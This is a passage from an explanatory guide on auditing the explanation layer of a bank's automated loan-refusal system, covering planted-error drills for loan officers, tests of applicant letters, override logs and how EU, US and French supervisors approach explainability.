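Auditors can directly test whether officers catch the system's mistakes by putting seeded errors, cases with a known wrong output, into their files. Checking calculations and documents does not show this, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address the Act's requirement for effective oversight.

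The FCA experiment is a useful model. Belton and colleagues asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they were applying for credit and judge five decisions, three of which were wrong refusals. The control group saw an overview of the data available to the algorithm. Other groups saw which features the algorithm used and how important they were, and one group also saw its exact decision rule. The table shows the approximate share of people who challenged each wrong refusal.

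| Reason the refusal was wrong | Data overview | Features and their importance | Data, features and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Too much weight on one feature | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| A relevant feature ignored | 51% | 40% | 31% |

Information about the features slightly helped people spot incorrect data but made them worse at noticing bad logic. In one case, the algorithm refused someone with an income of £180,000 because of past debt collection accounts and ignored everything else. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw how the algorithm worked may have checked whether it had followed its rule rather than whether the rule made sense. These people were also more confident that they could challenge wrong decisions.

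The participants were not loan officers, and every group saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations are worse than none. It still gives auditors a reason to plant several kinds of error.

In the bank's drill, each officer handles some files with the SHAP chart and some without it, and the auditor randomly chooses which files have it. Officers know they are in a drill but not which files contain errors. The auditor uses closed or artificial files so that no real applicant receives a planted refusal. Half the errors are wrong inputs, such as a mistyped income, and half are refusals based on one minor feature despite the applicant's strong finances.

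| Planted errors caught | With chart | Without chart |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | 27 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Bad logic | 15 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Total | 42 of 60 (70%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |

A vendor might advertise the five-point improvement, but its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/60 + 0.65 × 0.35/60) ≈ 0.17

or about 17 points. The chart's real effect could therefore be anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 22. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 75%, the auditor would need

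(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 325

planted errors with the chart and as many without it. This assumes that the results are independent. If each officer worked only with the chart or only without it, a few careless officers could distort the comparison, and the auditor would need more cases.

The results for each type of error are more informative than the total. With the chart, officers caught 23 percentage points more of the wrong inputs, with a margin of error of 20 points, so it probably helped them. They caught 13 points fewer of the logic errors, but the margin of error was 25 points, so this result doesn't show that the chart did harm. The drill also has to include correct files, because an officer who rejected every file would catch every error.

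### Step 6: Check what applicants understood

An applicant may understand a letter's contents and still be unable to use them. In the FCA experiment, people who saw the importance of each feature were 16 to 18 percentage points more likely than the control group to identify the most important one, but they were worse overall at judging whether the decisions were correct. Belton and colleagues therefore recommend testing the decisions people make, not just asking whether they find an explanation helpful.

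The auditor gives each of 100 customers a copy of the bank's letter and a short description of the fictional applicant who received it. In half the letters, one recorded fact contradicts the description. The customers decide whether to contest the refusal and on what grounds. They also answer whether savings alone would have been enough for approval. According to the letter, they would not.

The pass mark for this question is 80%, but only 58 of the 100 readers answer correctly. The margin of error is about 10 points, so the letter clearly fails. The panel should include people the bank has refused and people who find official letters difficult, because a panel of confident readers would make the letter look clearer than it is.

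### Step 7: Look for decisions that changed

Finally, the auditor checks whether explanations have ever led to an override, a data correction or a change to the model. For an override, the log should show that the officer opened the explanation first and then gave a reason connected to it. In its May 2026 checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor says that organisations should properly document oversight and match it to the level of risk (EDPS, 2026). According to DLA Piper, the checklist also covers performance indicators, appeals and root-cause analysis after failures.

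The bank logged 11 overrides of recommended refusals in a year. In four of them, the chart led the officer to notice an incorrect employment length of zero. The bank traced these errors to a faulty data feed and repaired it. This is good evidence that the explanations were useful, although four cases are too few to calculate a reliable rate.

If 2% of the 6,000 recommended refusals were wrong, there would be 120 errors a year, and officers who caught 70% of them, as in the drill, would make about 84 overrides. Officers made only 11, so either errors are much rarer, at around 0.3% of refusals, or officers check less carefully outside the drill. To find out which, the auditor could ask experienced staff to review 299 randomly chosen refusals that officers confirmed. If the error rate were 2%, they would expect to find several errors.

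If the log showed no overrides, the bank would need other evidence that its officers influence decisions. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines that still treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies a profile "without any actual influence on the result".

### The findings

The auditor can report the results in one table.

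| Claim | Evidence | Result | Duty it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored explanations match the model and records | No mismatches in 657 cases | Passed | Articles 12 and 26(6) |
| Suggested changes lead to approval | 0 of 299 failed for clear refusals; 6 of 299 for borderline ones | Passed for clear refusals, failed for borderline ones | Article 86; GDPR, Article 15 |
| Small data changes leave the main reason the same | It changed in 8 of 299 cases | Passed | Article 14(4)(c) |
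| The SHAP chart helps officers oversee the model | Chart predicted score changes in 294 of 299 cases; officers caught 42 of 60 errors with it and 39 of 60 without | Passed technically, failed for oversight | Articles 13(3)(d) and 14(4) |
| Applicants understand that savings alone are not enough | 58 of 100 answered correctly | Failed | Article 86; Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
| Explanations lead officers to correct decisions | 4 overrides and 1 repaired data feed | Some evidence; true error rate unknown | Articles 14(4)(d) and 26(2); GDPR, Article 22 |

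The SHAP chart fails for oversight because the bank required an improvement of at least ten points and the drill did not show one. This doesn't prove the chart is useless or that anyone has broken the law, but the vendor should stop presenting it as a general safeguard against wrong scores unless a larger drill supports that claim. The bank could reasonably keep the chart to find wrong inputs and use other checks for the model's logic.

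### How the proposal compares with existing practice

Banks already do much of this when they validate their models. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (July 2025) expects banks to review the explainability tools they use with machine-learning models at least once a year. It considers being able to replicate a model's decisions best practice, and expects banks to store the random seeds used in training. Explanations should be "robust, accurate and actionable", so that staff can judge a model's output before deciding whether to override it.

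The ECB also expects banks to treat excessive overrides as a strong sign that the model's design may be flawed, and to measure, where possible, whether overrides improve the model's performance. It advises them to record which explanation tools staff considered for each override. The ECB's guide covers models for calculating capital requirements, so it doesn't automatically apply to a purchased loan-approval system. It doesn't specify a drill with planted errors or a test of applicants' letters.

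US regulators give banks more freedom. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and still calls for banks to validate a vendor's product when they can't see its code. It sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI, so it wouldn't cover a layer that uses a language model to write its reasons.

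France's financial supervisor, the ACPR, comes closest to developing a comparable audit. The ACPR (2020) suggested a two-part approach to auditing AI in finance, with one part covering code, data and documentation. According to its *Encadrement et surveillance de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), presented to the industry in July, the ACPR is still building its audit method, and explainability is one of four priorities.

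The ACPR distinguishes how an explanation is produced from how its audience receives it, and warns that explanations can mislead people. It invited financial companies to workshops on AI systems already in use, starting in summer 2026, and planned a discussion paper on explainability for late 2026 or early 2027. At the time of the presentation, the French parliament had not yet confirmed the ACPR's role as a market surveillance authority under the Act.

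The FCA experiment did more to test people but did not examine a real bank's system, and its findings do not set regulatory expectations for firms. The seven steps combine this kind of experiment with the recalculations and record checks used in bank validation. No regulator has yet shown that this combination works in practice.

### Cost, independence and small lenders

Once the auditor has the records and the model, recalculating 657 explanations should take little time. Testing the officers takes longer. If one file in five contains a planted error and each file takes five minutes, a drill with 60 errors with the chart and 60 without it takes 50 hours of officers' time. With 325 errors in each condition, it takes about 270 hours. If only one file in twenty contains an error, which is closer to ordinary work, the larger drill takes more than 1,000 hours.

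A bank could run the small drill first to find obvious problems and pay for the larger one only if it wants to claim a moderate improvement. It should not present an inconclusive small drill as proof that the layer is safe.

The auditor should not have built or sold the layer, and the fee should not depend on the result. The ECB expects people who have developed a bank's models to wait for a "prudent cool-off period" before validating models there. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, reviewers also need enough expertise to challenge a model and enough influence to get it changed. An internal team could meet these conditions if it reports to someone other than the manager who bought the system, while an outside firm that hopes to sell the bank a replacement layer might not.

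A small lender should first make sure it has records to audit. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* describes readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations. Common gaps included missing inventories of AI systems and no proof that the organisations kept the right logs. Sharma, who runs a consultancy, recommends starting with the inventory, then recording why each system is or isn't high-risk, naming its overseers, and testing whether the logs and incident procedures work.

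After that, a lender with a few hundred refusals a year could recompute 59 of them, check the suggested changes and test its letter on a few dozen customers. A lender with fewer than 59 refusals could check them all. Neither could run a large drill alone, but the vendor could organise one across several lenders. With 20 lenders, each would need to contribute about 17 planted errors with the chart and 17 without it. If one file in five contained an error, that would take about 14 hours of officers' time per lender. An auditor independent of the vendor should choose the errors and analyse the results. Each lender should still check its own overrides, because an average across 20 lenders could hide one whose officers approve everything the system recommends.
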